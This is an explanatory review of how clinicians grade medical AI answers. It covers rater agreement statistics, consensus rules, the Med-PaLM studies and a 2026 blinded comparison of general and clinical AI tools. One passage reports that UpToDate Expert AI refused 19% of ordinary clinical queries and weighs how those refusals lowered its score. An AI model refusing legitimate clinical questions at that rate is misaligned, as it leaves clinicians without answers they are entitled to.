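# Clinical evaluation of medical question-answering systems: rater disagreement, consensus criteria and the limits of benchmark-style testing

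## How clinicians grade medical answers and how their agreement is measured

A medical question-answering system is a computer program that takes questions about health or medicine in ordinary language and replies in ordinary language. Nearly all current ones run on large language models, programs that learn to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. Some, such as ChatGPT, are general chatbots, while others, such as OpenEvidence, serve doctors and draw on the medical literature. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that more than 40 million people a day asked ChatGPT about health in early 2026. It also cites a survey of more than 1,000 physicians, of whom 45% used OpenEvidence for clinical questions and 15.6% used ChatGPT.

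Researchers mostly test these systems in one of two ways, the first of which is to give them an exam. In *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020) built MedQA, a widely used collection of multiple-choice questions from professional medical board exams. It has 12,723 questions in English, 34,251 in simplified Chinese and 14,123 in traditional Chinese. The correct options are fixed in advance, so a program can score the answers without any judgement. Their best method, which combined a document search with a model that read the results, answered 36.7% of the English questions correctly. Language models have since scored far higher.

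Multiple-choice exams are inexpensive to run and their scores are easy to reproduce, but patients don't ask multiple-choice questions. They describe a pain in the leg and get back several paragraphs, which may be right about the disease and wrong about how soon to see someone. Researchers therefore have people, usually clinicians, grade these answers. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed 71 such studies. In 51 of them, the raters (the people who grade the answers) were all clinicians from a single specialty. Forty-seven studies had five raters or fewer, and 22 of those had only one or two. The most common tool was a five-point scale. Most studies had raters judge accuracy, and about half had them judge relevance or completeness, but only 12 had them judge whether an answer could do harm.

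### Getting one answer out of several opinions

To score a system, researchers need a single answer to treat as correct, called the reference standard. When the clinicians on a panel disagree, researchers need a rule for choosing that answer, and the choice of rule can change the system's score substantially.

In an invented example, three clinicians read 100 vignettes (short written descriptions of made-up patients) and each judges how urgently the patient needs care. All three agree on 70 vignettes and split two against one on the other 30. A system taking the same test matches the clinicians on 63 of the 70 agreed vignettes. On the 30 split ones, it gives the majority's answer 15 times, the dissenter's answer 9 times, and an answer that none of the three chose 6 times.

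| Rule | Treatment of the 30 split vignettes | The system's score |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | The answer of two clinicians is correct | 78 of 100 (78%) |
| Unanimity | Researchers leave them out | 63 of 70 (90%) |
| Union of all answers | Either answer is correct | 87 of 100 (87%) |
| Adjudication | A further clinician, or a discussion, picks one of the two answers | Anywhere from 63% to 87% |
| Delphi rounds | The panel votes again after seeing one another's views | Unknown until the new votes are in |

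The system gave the same 100 answers in every row. Requiring unanimity inflates its score because the vignettes that divide clinicians tend to be the hard ones, and those are dropped. The union rule is reasonable in that either course may be defensible when competent clinicians differ, but it also gives full credit for matching a dissenter who was simply wrong. Adjudication depends heavily on one person, or on whoever argues best. Delphi rounds are meant to avoid this. Panel members answer separately, see a summary of the others' answers, usually without names, and answer again until their views settle or the organisers stop. It is hard to tell from the votes whether the panel has settled on the truth or on the most popular first guess.

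Studies often combine these rules. Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, needed a correct diagnosis for each of 240 breast biopsies. Three internationally known breast pathologists first read all the slides separately and agreed unanimously on 180. They settled the rest by discussion in four full-day meetings, using a modified Delphi method. Requiring unanimity from the separate readings would have excluded a quarter of the cases. In 17 cases, the experts first disagreed, then chose a different diagnosis from the one the participating pathologists gave most often. The results changed little when Elmore and colleagues used the participants' most common diagnosis for those 17 cases or left the cases out.

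### Agreement and chance

How much a reference standard is worth depends partly on how far the raters agreed before anyone applied a rule. The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of answers to which both raters gave the same grade. Suppose two clinicians each mark the same 100 answers as pass or fail:

| | Rater B passes | Rater B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Rater A passes** | 90 | 4 |
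| **Rater A fails** | 4 | 2 |

They agree on 90 + 2 answers, so agreement is 92%. That sounds excellent. But each rater passed 94 answers out of 100, and two people who passed 94% of answers at random, without reading any of them, would also agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa is the usual correction for this. Honda and Ohyama (2020), in *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, give the formula for two raters and two grades:

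κ = (pₐ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₑ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Here pₐ is the observed agreement, p₁ and p₂ are the shares of answers that each rater passed, and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. In the example, pₑ is 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06, or 0.887, so two graders who each passed 94% of answers at random would agree on almost 89 answers in 100. The two clinicians' agreement exceeded chance by 3.3 percentage points out of a possible 11.3, which gives a kappa of 0.0328 / 0.1128, or about 0.29.

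Kappa is low here because the grades are lopsided. If the two clinicians had still disagreed on eight answers but agreed on 46 passes and 46 fails, chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.84. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, use the term "kappa paradox" for high agreement and low kappa in the same data when one grade dominates. For the same reason, they warn against comparing kappa values between studies except in broad terms.

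The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed a different estimate of chance, and his coefficient, AC1, keeps the outer shape of the formula. Honda and Ohyama set out the reasoning. Gwet supposed that raters usually know what they are doing and only sometimes grade at random. If at least one of two raters is guessing between pass and fail, they will agree half the time. How often guessing happens is not something the data can reveal, so Gwet approximated it by 4π(1 − π), where π is the average share of answers that the raters pass. This quantity is 1 when passes and fails are equally common and shrinks towards 0 as one grade takes over. Half of it is the chance term:

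AC1 = (pₐ − pₑ*) / (1 − pₑ*), where pₑ* = 2π(1 − π)

With π at 0.94, pₑ* is 0.113, and AC1 is (0.92 − 0.113) / 0.887, or about 0.91. When two raters have equal pass rates, Gwet's chance term equals one minus Cohen's. The two coefficients therefore differ widely here, but they are equal when passes and fails are equally common.

The common labels for agreement make it harder to tell whether agreement is poor or excellent. The statisticians Landis and Koch called kappa values from 0.21 to 0.40 "fair" and those above 0.80 "almost perfect", but admitted that the cut-offs were arbitrary. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* applies these labels to both coefficients. In its data on schizoid personality disorder, four pairs of raters agreed on 88% to 100% of diagnoses. For one pair, kappa was 0.565, or "moderate", while AC1 was 0.757, or "substantial". Geijer and colleagues object to using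 the same labels for both, because Landis and Koch made their scale for kappa and AC1 treats chance agreement differently.

A stronger reason for caution with AC1 is that it can be high on a lopsided set of grades even when the raters cannot tell a bad answer from a good one. The two people in the earlier example, who pass 94% of answers without reading them, would agree about 88.7% of the time. Their kappa would correctly be zero, but their AC1 would be about 0.87. Kappa, however, can be near zero even for careful raters if they happen to get a batch of good answers. Because the rare failures usually matter most in a medical system, the plain table is more informative than either coefficient. In the worked example, both clinicians failed only two of the ten answers that at least one of them failed.

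### A case from vascular surgery

The same thing happens in published evaluations. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Quality, readability, and clinical-risk signals of default public-interface LLM responses*, put 22 patient questions about blood-vessel disease and surgery to five public chatbots in May 2026. Two vascular surgeons, each with more than ten years' experience, graded the 110 answers without being told which chatbot had written each one. On one scale, from 0 to 2, they graded how well each answer followed clinical guidelines. They gave the same grade to 108 of the 110 answers (98.2%), but their kappa was 0.491.

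The published figures are consistent with both surgeons giving 107 answers the top grade and one answer the middle grade, and disagreeing on two others, one in each direction. Agreement would then be 98.2%, kappa 0.491 and AC1 about 0.98. If both surgeons had given the middle-grade answer the top grade instead, agreement would still have been 98.2%, but kappa would have fallen just below zero. The study's confidence interval for kappa runs from slightly below zero to 1, so the estimate is very imprecise.

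The answers the two surgeons graded differently also affected the result. A senior vascular surgeon settled the final grades, and three of the 110 answers fell short of the top grade. If the two surgeons had agreed on only one of those three, the senior surgeon decided the other two. A more lenient adjudicator could then have reported only one flawed answer from the same two sets of grades.

An anaesthetist also graded 25 of the answers independently and matched the final grade on 24 of them (96%). This agreement was lower than the surgeons' 98.2%, but kappa was higher, at 0.648.

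Chance can also inflate agreement when there are more than two raters or categories. Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models classify the grading criteria of HealthBench, a large set of medical conversations with physicians' grades, as factual, procedural or normative. The models agreed 80% of the time, but because most of the criteria were normative, they would have agreed 65% of the time by chance. A version of kappa for several raters was 0.43.

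### Scales with more than two grades

On a five-point scale a disagreement between 4 and 5 is a small matter and one between 1 and 5 is not. Plain kappa counts them the same. Weighted kappa gives each disagreement a size, and in the common quadratic version that size is the square of the distance between the two grades:

κ_w = 1 − (observed average squared distance) / (average squared distance expected by chance)

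Gwet's AC2 is the weighted version of AC1, as weighted kappa is of kappa. Zhong and colleagues used quadratic weights throughout. The weights made no difference on the guideline scale if the surgeons only ever used two neighbouring grades, but they did when the surgeons scored each answer from 0 to 4 for whether it showed its authorship, sources, date and disclosures. On that scale, the same two surgeons gave identical scores to 89.1% of the same 110 answers, and weighted kappa was 0.898. Exact agreement was lower than on the guideline scale, but the coefficient was much higher because the scores were more spread out and weighting gave partial credit for near misses.

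For totals and averages, where exact matches are rare, researchers use the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers. Three variances go into it: σ²(answers), how much the answers differ in quality; σ²(raters), how much some raters are stricter than others overall; and σ²(error), everything else, including one rater's odd view of one answer. For a single rater,

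ICC₁ = σ²(answers) / [σ²(answers) + σ²(raters) + σ²(error)]

and for the mean of k raters,

ICCₖ = σ²(answers) / [σ²(answers) + (σ²(raters) + σ²(error)) / k]

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) for the mean of several raters is never lower than the ICC for a single rater, because averaging cancels out some of the differences between individual raters. For example, the same grades can give an ICC of 0.40 for a single rater and 0.77 for the mean of five. Readers therefore need to know which ICC a study reports.

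Another choice is whether to include σ²(raters) in the formula. Suppose one clinician scores four answers 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a stricter colleague scores them 1, 2, 3 and 4. They never give the same answer the same score. The single-rater ICC is 0.77 with σ²(raters) in the formula and 1 without it, because both clinicians rank the answers identically and space them the same distance apart. Geijer and colleagues call what the first version measures agreement and what the second measures consistency. Consistency is enough for deciding which of two systems is better, provided every rater grades both. It is not enough for deciding whether a system meets a fixed standard, because the result would depend on which clinician graded it.

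Like kappa, the ICC depends on the material being rated. If all the answers are about equally good, σ²(answers) is close to zero and the ICC will be low, however careful the raters are. Geijer and colleagues repeat the advice to use at least 30 varied items and three raters. They also suggest reporting two or more measures of agreement, which should lead to the same conclusion, although agreement and kappa did not in the vascular study.

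### Clinicians disagree without any AI

Clinicians disagree about ordinary patients and slides about as much as they disagree about the systems' answers. The answers can be long, vague or strange, but that may not be the only reason agreement is low.

Some of the best evidence on agreement comes from breast biopsies. Elmore and colleagues recruited 115 practising pathologists in eight US states and gave each of them 60 of the 240 cases, one slide per case. Of the resulting 6,900 diagnoses, 75.3% matched the experts' reference standard, but the rate varied widely by diagnosis. It was 96% for invasive cancer, 87% for plainly benign tissue, 84% for ductal carcinoma in situ (abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts) and 48% for atypia (an abnormal growth of cells that is not cancer but raises the risk of it). In the 2,070 readings of atypia slides, pathologists diagnosed benign tissue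 719 times and carcinoma in situ 353 times, and a woman's treatment could differ a good deal between those two diagnoses.

Overall agreement also depends on the mix of cases. Elmore and colleagues deliberately included many difficult ones, so atypia made up 30% of the test set, compared with 4% to 10% of biopsies in practice. A more typical set would probably have raised overall agreement above 75.3% without any pathologist reading a slide differently. Any single agreement figure for a medical AI system also depends on which cases were included.

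Lower skill may partly explain why the pathologists in the study disagreed with the experts, since those who saw more breast cases each week did somewhat better. But the experts' own first readings of the atypia cases matched their later consensus only 80% of the time. When 49 pathologists read the same slides twice, at least nine months apart, they repeated their earlier diagnosis on 53% of the atypia cases, only about ten points more than the 43% on which two different pathologists agreed. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from slides that sit on a boundary between diagnoses, and less of it from pathologists who hold to firmly different standards. The grading of AI answers looks similar in this respect, since Borgohain and Mariathas found that the identity of the physician accounted for just 2.4% of the variation in HealthBench grades.

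Agreement is harder to reach in psychiatry, where clinicians have no slide to examine. Before publishing the fifth edition of the American diagnostic manual, the DSM-5, its developers ran trials at 11 academic centres. Two clinicians interviewed the same patient on separate occasions, in their usual manner, without knowing each other's diagnosis. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013) reports usable results for 23 diagnoses. Kappa was 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder and 0.28 for major depressive disorder, for which it ranged from 0.13 to 0.42 across four sites.

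The kappa paradox does not explain that result. At the Houston site, 36% of patients had major depression and 42% had post-traumatic stress disorder, so neither diagnosis was rare and chance agreement was close to a half for both. The kappas of 0.25 and 0.69 imply that the clinicians there agreed on roughly 65% of patients about depression and 85% about post-traumatic stress. An editorial published alongside the trials, *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, attributes this difference to the criteria for depression, which cover everyone from gravely disabled patients to people who never seek treatment, and to the anxiety that often accompanies depression. Some of the disagreement may also have arisen because patients told the second clinician things they had not told the first. The trials could not separate this from differences in the clinicians' judgement.

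The psychiatric trials also used different labels for kappa values than Landis and Koch. A kappa of 0.28 was "questionable" in the trials but would be "fair" on Landis and Koch's scale. The vascular surgeons' kappa of 0.491 would be "good" on the trials' scale and "moderate" on Landis and Koch's.

### Reliability and validity

Everything so far concerns reliability, which is the extent to which different raters, or the same rater on another day, give the same grade. Validity is a separate matter. A grade is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure, such as whether a patient who followed the advice would be safe. (Yang and colleagues use "reliability" in another sense, for the trustworthiness of the AI's answers.)

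*DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* uses fever to show the difference between reliability and validity. Two clinicians with thermometers will agree very well on who has a fever, but if they considered fever a disease, their highly reliable diagnosis would group together patients with quite different illnesses. The paper also argues that a diagnosis cannot be valid unless it is reliable, since patients whom clinicians classify inconsistently cannot be expected to share a cause or respond to the same treatment. That seems right for a single clinician's diagnosis, but it applies less well to panels, where the mean rating from many inconsistent raters can be stable enough to use.

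Any two people who mark an exam such as MedQA against its answer key will get the same score, so the marking is perfectly reliable. Re-marking can't show whether a high score means the system would give good advice to a worried patient, which is a question of validity.

Yang and colleagues found studies in which clinicians scored answers for empathy or for how easily a patient would understand them, which patients are better placed to judge. They also found that "usefulness" could mean relevance, completeness or clarity, depending on the study. Two doctors might therefore agree closely on a score and still be wrong about how a patient would see the answer, or be measuring something other than what readers of the study assume.

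Even the experts in the biopsy study could not claim that their diagnoses were fully valid. Elmore and colleagues had no evidence that the panel's diagnoses predicted the women's later outcomes any better than the diagnoses of the pathologists it was correcting did. Testing this would require following the patients.

In the vascular study, surgeons gave 107 of the 110 answers the top rating on a guideline scale, but the same answers scored poorly for readability. Zhong and colleagues ran every answer through six readability formulas, and none met the recommended level on all six. Even the easiest-reading chatbot averaged a US school grade of about 11.5, against a target of six. These formulas count features such as word and sentence length, so they are only a rough guide to what a patient would understand, and some of the difficulty comes from necessary drug names. Zhong and colleagues conclude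 that the high ratings do not establish that the answers are clinically sufficient or safe for patients deciding alone. No patients or caregivers helped write the questions, and they say that research is still needed on whether patients understand the answers or act differently after reading them.

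## Blinded panels comparing answers: Med-PaLM and the 2026 test of clinical tools

In the vascular study, the surgeons gave almost every chatbot answer the top grade for following guidelines. That result would be easier to interpret if a doctor had answered the same 22 questions and the surgeons had graded both sets of answers without knowing which was the doctor's. Google's researchers based their tests of Med-PaLM, a language model adapted for medicine, on this kind of comparison.

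In *Large language models encode clinical knowledge* (2023), Singhal, Azizi and colleagues used 140 medical questions of the kind the public asks. One hundred were common web searches about symptoms and diseases, 20 had been sent to the US National Library of Medicine, and 20 were about medicines. A panel of clinicians wrote an answer to each question, and so did two Google models. These were Flan-PaLM, a general model, and Med-PaLM, a version of Flan-PaLM given some extra training on example answers from clinicians. A second panel of nine clinicians from the US, the UK and India then rated all the answers without knowing where they came from.

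The rating form had twelve questions. One asked whether the answer agreed with the scientific consensus, and two asked how severe and how likely any harm would be if someone acted on it. Six asked for signs of correct or incorrect comprehension, recall and reasoning. The last three asked about content that should not be there, missing content, and information that would be wrong for some group of patients.

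| Raters' judgement | Flan-PaLM | Med-PaLM | Clinicians' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the scientific consensus | 61.9% | 92.6% | 92.9% |
| Contains inappropriate or incorrect content | 16.1% | 18.7% | 1.4% |
| Omits important information | 47.6% | 15.3% | 11.1% |
| Could lead to harm | 29.7% | 5.9% | 5.7% |
| Contains biased information | 7.9% | 0.8% | 1.4% |

Med-PaLM's answers scored about the same as the clinicians' on consensus and harm, but raters found inappropriate or incorrect content in them 13 times as often as in the clinicians'. An answer can get the main point right and still include a sentence that is wrong or irrelevant. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the extra training led Med-PaLM to give more detailed answers, so that it left less out but made more errors. The five lay raters found 91.1% of the clinicians' answers helpful, compared with 80.3% of Med-PaLM's.

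Only one clinician rated each answer, so agreement between raters can't be calculated. A harm rate of 5.9% amounts to about eight answers, each flagged by the one clinician who happened to rate it. The preprint, *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2022), gave harm rates of 5.8% for Med-PaLM and 6.5% for the clinicians, which put the model slightly ahead. The journal version put the model slightly behind, with the clinicians' figure changed by about one answer in 140.

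The team first tested the form with three clinicians, who each rated 25 answers from each of the three sources, and rewrote the instructions until the clinicians' ratings converged. This is some evidence that clinicians can learn to use the form in the same way, but it doesn't show whether the nine raters did. The harm scale was another concern. The team took its grades from a US government format for classifying harm during medical care, and noted that physicians often disagree about severity even in that setting, where they know what happened to the patient.

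### Choosing between two answers

For the next version of the model, Singhal, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Toward expert-level medical question answering with large language models*, recruited 15 physicians and had three of them rate each answer to the same 140 questions. This time they could measure agreement, and they reported it as "very good" on ten of the twelve questions and "good" on the other two. Their measure was Randolph's kappa, which treats chance agreement as fixed by the number of grades on offer:

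κ = (pₐ − 1/q) / (1 − 1/q)

Here pₐ is the observed agreement and q is the number of grades. For a yes-or-no question, chance agreement is always a half, however rarely anyone answers yes. The two clinicians in the earlier example, whose Cohen's kappa was 0.29, would have a Randolph's kappa of 0.84, or "very good". The team chose this measure because some faults were rare. Like AC1, though, it can be high even when raters miss those faults. The two questions with lower agreement were about missing and unnecessary content, so the physicians disagreed more about how much an answer should contain.

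In this first test, none of the differences between Med-PaLM 2 and the physicians was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the team judged that 140 questions were too few to detect differences of the size it saw. The team then used a larger set of 1,066 questions and a different task. A physician saw two answers to the same question side by side, in random order and without being told their sources. On each of nine axes, the physician chose one answer or declared a tie. The axes included which answer better reflected medical consensus, which left out more important information and which was more likely to cause harm.

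In the study's preprint, *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models*, Singhal, Tu and colleagues (2023) expected that comparing answers in pairs would reduce variation between raters, because a strict rater and a lenient one can still agree on which answer is better. The method also shows differences between two answers that would both get the top grade on a form.

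Physicians preferred Med-PaLM 2's answers to other physicians' answers on eight of the nine axes. In 72.9% of pairs, they thought its answer better reflected medical consensus. On the remaining axis, inaccurate or irrelevant content, the physician-written answers did better, as the clinicians' answers had in the first study.

The high agreement figures come from the test of single answers, which found no clear difference between the model and the physicians, and do not apply to these paired choices. In the paired test, one physician judged each pair, and Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assess how much raters' preferences varied. With more than a thousand pairs, the overall percentages are fairly precise for this group of 15 physicians, but another group might have preferred different answers.

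### Length and the missing patient

Length is one likely reason for this preference. On the 140-question set, the median Med-PaLM 2 answer had 794 characters (roughly 130 words), while the median physician's answer had 337.5 (about 55 words). That difference alone could produce much of the pattern across the nine axes. A longer answer has more chances to mention a relevant fact, which counted as better recall, and is less likely to omit something important. It also has more chances to include something it shouldn't, the one axis on which Med-PaLM 2 lost.

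Answer length probably doesn't explain the whole result, since a longer answer is not obviously closer to medical consensus. Med-PaLM 2's answers were also longer than the first Med-PaLM's, yet raters found inaccurate or irrelevant content in them no more often. But Singhal and colleagues accept that length may have helped the model. To find out how much, researchers would have to compare answers of similar length or ask the physicians to write 130-word answers.

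The physicians had no time limit and could use reference works, so the pressure of a busy clinic does not explain their short answers. But they were told to write something useful for a lay reader of average reading ability, without knowing who was asking or why. A doctor who knew that the person asking about a cough was 70 and smoked would have had more to say, or would have asked a question first. Each physician also wrote only one answer per question, so the model was compared with one doctor's unrevised attempt, not with the best that doctors can do.

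A preference also shows only which answer is better, not whether either is good enough. In the first Med-PaLM study, raters judged 92.9% of the clinicians' answers to be in line with consensus. The physicians' answers in the paired test came from the same procedure. If raters would have judged about 93% of these to be in line with consensus too, then in at least 65% of pairs the rater preferred Med-PaLM 2's answer to one that met that standard. Med-PaLM 2's advantage is real, but smaller than "better than doctors 73% of the time" suggests.

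How well a model's answers compare also depends on who wrote the alternatives and who judges them. In a pilot, the team used 20 questions that specialists at Stanford had sent to a consultation service while treating patients. A specialist and a generalist each wrote an answer, and Med-PaLM 2 wrote one with the help of web searches. Eleven generalists and one specialist ranked the three answers to each question. Specialist raters preferred the model's answer to the generalist's 65% of the time, while generalist raters were evenly divided. Both groups preferred the specialist's answer to the model's about 60% of the time.

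The pilot is too small to settle much. With one specialist rater per question, the 65% preference for the model's answers over the generalists' means 13 choices out of 20, and 20 coin tosses would give a split at least that uneven about one time in four. Specialists also rated harm separately, and those ratings did not follow the preferences. They considered 17 of the model's 20 answers harmless, compared with 19 of the generalists' and 18 of the specialists' own.

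### Twelve clinicians and six systems

The makers of Med-PaLM 2, a specialised medical model, also compared it with general models. On the 140 questions, physicians gave it and GPT-4 similar ratings on most axes but judged Med-PaLM 2 less likely to cause harm. In June 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a comparison that favoured general models, *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, by Krithik Vishwanath, Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York.

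The specialised tools were OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, which is part of a reference work long used by doctors. The general models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The journal's *Peer Review File* (2026), which contains the reviewers' reports and the team's replies, shows that the first version of the study had no human raters. It relied on MedQA exam questions and on HealthBench, a test made by OpenAI, with an OpenAI model as the only grader and another OpenAI model among the systems tested. One reviewer called this circular, and the editor asked for a blinded evaluation by clinicians.

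The published study has three parts. In the first, the systems answered 500 MedQA questions. Gemini got 97.4% right and GPT 94.2%, while the two clinical tools got around 89%, according to The Jerusalem Post's *A surprise in the AI world* (2026). The second used 500 HealthBench items, on which GPT-5.2 scored highest. The team had replaced the single grader with a majority vote of the same three general models it was testing. After a second round of review, the team agreed to treat HealthBench as supplementary and the third part, the clinicians' ratings, as its main evidence.

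For the third part, the team sampled 100 queries that clinicians at NYU Langone had typed into the hospital's secure version of GPT, and removed anything that could identify a patient. It added a sixth system, the AI summaries that appear above Google search results, as a baseline. Twelve US clinicians rated the answers without knowing which system had produced them. Three clinicians, assigned at random, scored each answer from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, and marked whether it contained anything harmful or made up. The study thus returned to grading answers one at a time, and its statistical model adjusted for differences in how strict the raters were.

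| System | Mean score (1 to 4) | Queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.62 | 1–3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.54 | 1–3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.52 | 1–3% |
| Google AI Overviews | 3.27 | 6% |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 | 1–3% |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 | 19% |

The three general models ranked highest. Every significant difference was between one of them and one of the other three systems, so the two clinical tools were not significantly better than a free search summary.

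### Agreement on the ranking but not on the answers

The study found little agreement on scores for individual answers but much more on the ranking of the six systems. For the scores, Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.10 and 0.20. (Alpha resembles weighted kappa but works with any number of raters, and it is 0 when agreement is no better than chance.) The team called this "fair", though on Landis and Koch's scale that label starts at 0.21. For the ranking, Kendall's W was 0.651. W is 1 when all raters put the systems in the same order and close to 0 when their orders are unrelated. With twelve raters, a W of 0.651 means that the average correlation between two raters' rankings was about 0.62. All twelve placed the general models above the clinical tools.

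Both results can hold because each system's mean rests on 300 ratings, so one clinician's unusual rating of one answer hardly affects it. Most scores were also 3 or 4, and such limited variation can keep alpha low even though raters were within one point of each other 89% to 95% of the time. The ranking is therefore much more trustworthy than any single score, which helps someone choosing between systems but not someone who wants to know whether a particular answer was safe.

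Averaging removes only the errors that differ between raters. If all twelve clinicians liked fluent, well-organised answers, that preference would remain in the means and also raise W.

Raters can agree closely on average and still dispute many answers. Their agreement on harm was 0.86 on a coefficient that, for yes-or-no judgements, is twice the proportion of agreeing pairs minus one, so pairs of raters agreed 93% of the time. When three raters split on an answer, two of the three possible pairs disagree. Disagreement in 7% of pairs therefore implies a split on about 10% of answers, or some 60 of the 600, where at least one clinician saw harmful content and at least one did not. Whether such an answer counts as harmful depends on the rule for combining the three opinions, and a majority rule would ignore any harm that only one clinician reported.

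The study found no significant difference between the systems in harmful or made-up content. With 100 queries per system, it could have missed a difference in something rare, so this is weak evidence that the systems are equally safe and no evidence that the general models are safer. In the Jerusalem Post article, Ido Wolf, who directs the oncology division at Ichilov Medical Center, summed up the study with the words "General models won on all parameters," but they did not win on harmful or made-up content.

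### Where the gap came from

Presentation explained part of the gap. OpenEvidence had the lowest score for clarity, at 2.84, and the team concluded that its weakness was communication, not knowledge. If the overall score is a simple mean of the four scales, OpenEvidence averaged 3.37 on the other three, which is closer to the general models but still below them. Most of the raters' written comments on low-scoring answers complained of incomplete content or missing safety information, and comments about disorganised answers were disproportionately about OpenEvidence.

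Refusals may account for much of UpToDate's low score. The team counted 1,800 ratings, three for every system on every query, so the ratings seem to include refusals. If raters gave each refusal the lowest score on every scale, UpToDate's answers to the remaining 81 queries averaged about 3.7, level with Gemini. This assumption is extreme, since a rater might reasonably give a refusal a high score for safety. A clinician who needs an answer is still worse off with a tool that declines one query in five, but a single mean does not show how much of a low score comes from refusals and how much from bad answers.

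The systems also ran under different conditions. The team queried the general models through their programming interfaces, with web search switched on, but typed queries into the clinical tools by hand because those had no such interface. A reviewer suggested matching the answers for length or format. The team declined, arguing that a wordy or badly laid-out answer is a real defect for clinicians. That is a fair argument if the question is which product a clinician would rather read, but not if it is whether general models have more medical knowledge than specialised ones, as the study's title suggests.

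### The companies' replies

Both companies rejected the study. Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, a news article in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, reports that OpenEvidence wrote to the editors of the journal that published the study to demand a retraction and a public apology. Its cofounder Daniel Nadler complained that the general models could have seen the benchmark questions in training. This is a serious objection to the MedQA and HealthBench results, and the reviewers had raised it too, but it has little force against the results on the 100 clinical queries, which had never been public.

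UpToDate objected that nobody else could reproduce the sample and that the study had no rigorous reference standard. The team had published its scoring guide and some sample queries, but not the full set. Keeping the queries private protects them from contamination but prevents anyone else from checking them, and it is hard to see how a study could avoid both problems. UpToDate is right about the reference standard, because the study relied only on the judgment of three clinicians to decide what counted as a correct answer to these queries.

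OpenEvidence also alleged a conflict of interest. It said that the authors had asked for access to its system to power a competing tool, and that the paper appeared after the company refused. Oermann replied that the team stood by the study and had disclosed its relevant interests as the rules required. If the company's account is correct, the conflict could have influenced earlier decisions, such as which queries to use and what to score, but not the clinicians' ratings, because they did not know which system they were rating.

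The choice of queries may matter most, because they came from clinicians who had decided to ask GPT. Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at a Harvard-affiliated research centre and was not involved in the study, told Spichak that he looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence and uses a general model for tricky cases. If other clinicians divide their questions the same way, a sample of GPT queries will contain few of the questions that OpenEvidence handles best.

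A later preprint, also using physicians who did not know which system they were judging, found that OpenEvidence outperformed the general models. None of its authors worked for OpenEvidence, but the company helped design and carry out the data collection and paid the physicians. iatroX's blog post *OpenEvidence vs ChatGPT and the Frontier Models* criticizes each study for taking its "real queries" from users of a rival product. Two careful blinded panels can reach opposite conclusions because blinding does not affect which questions the raters see.

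### From a preferred answer to better medicine

Even so, blinded comparison is a clear improvement on asking two surgeons whether a chatbot's answers seem good. Raters who don't know whether a machine or a colleague wrote an answer can't score it on that basis, although a distinctive length or layout may give the source away. Rating several sources on the same questions also makes it possible to interpret a score of 3.5 by comparing it with the others. Real queries contain the vague wording and odd requests that exam writers remove. Rodman and Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who was also not involved, both considered the clinical queries the most convincing part of the 2026 study. Ghassemi added that general models would have an advantage on these queries because they are more fluent and conversational.

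Neither group of studies scored the quality of an answer's sources. Med-PaLM's raters judged whether an answer matched the medical consensus, but their forms had no item on references. A reviewer of the 2026 study pointed out that it did not compare the quality of citations, which are a main reason for using a tool like OpenEvidence. Joel Selanikio, a paediatrician at Georgetown, told Spichak that he gets better answers from OpenEvidence than from general models, partly because it gives references. A rater who doesn't open the references will give the same score to an answer with a sound citation and one with an irrelevant citation. Similarly, the raters' agreement of 0.95 on made-up content doesn't show that they checked for it, because raters who checked nothing would also have agreed.

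Counting preferences also gives every question the same weight. Suppose a system gives slightly fuller answers than a doctor to 95 questions about colds and sore knees, but tells five people with crushing chest pain to wait until Monday. It would win 95% of the comparisons and still be too dangerous for a hospital to use. Asking raters separately about harm helps, but only if the test includes enough dangerous cases to show a difference and the scoring rule does not let the majority outvote a single rater who notices the harm.

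Singhal and colleagues also point out that the best reply may be a request for more information, because whether a symptom is worrying often depends on the person's history. Their test allowed only one reply, and a rater comparing a good question with a thorough list of causes could easily prefer the list.

No patient's care depended on the answers in these comparisons. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*, reviews studies in which physicians judged AI systems on clinical reasoning and concludes that they do not establish safety or effectiveness in real care. Ghassemi likewise sees too little evidence that any of these tools improves patients' outcomes. Rodman thinks OpenEvidence and UpToDate should not be judged by outcomes, since nobody expects a reference work to change them by itself. That seems reasonable for looking up a dose, but less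 so for the tricky cases he takes to a general model, where the answer may change what he does next.

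## HealthBench and its consensus criteria

The blinded panels in the Med-PaLM studies and the 2026 comparison graded each answer or chose between two answers. For each conversation in HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, physicians instead listed what a good reply should and should not contain, and a language model checks every new reply against each item on that list.

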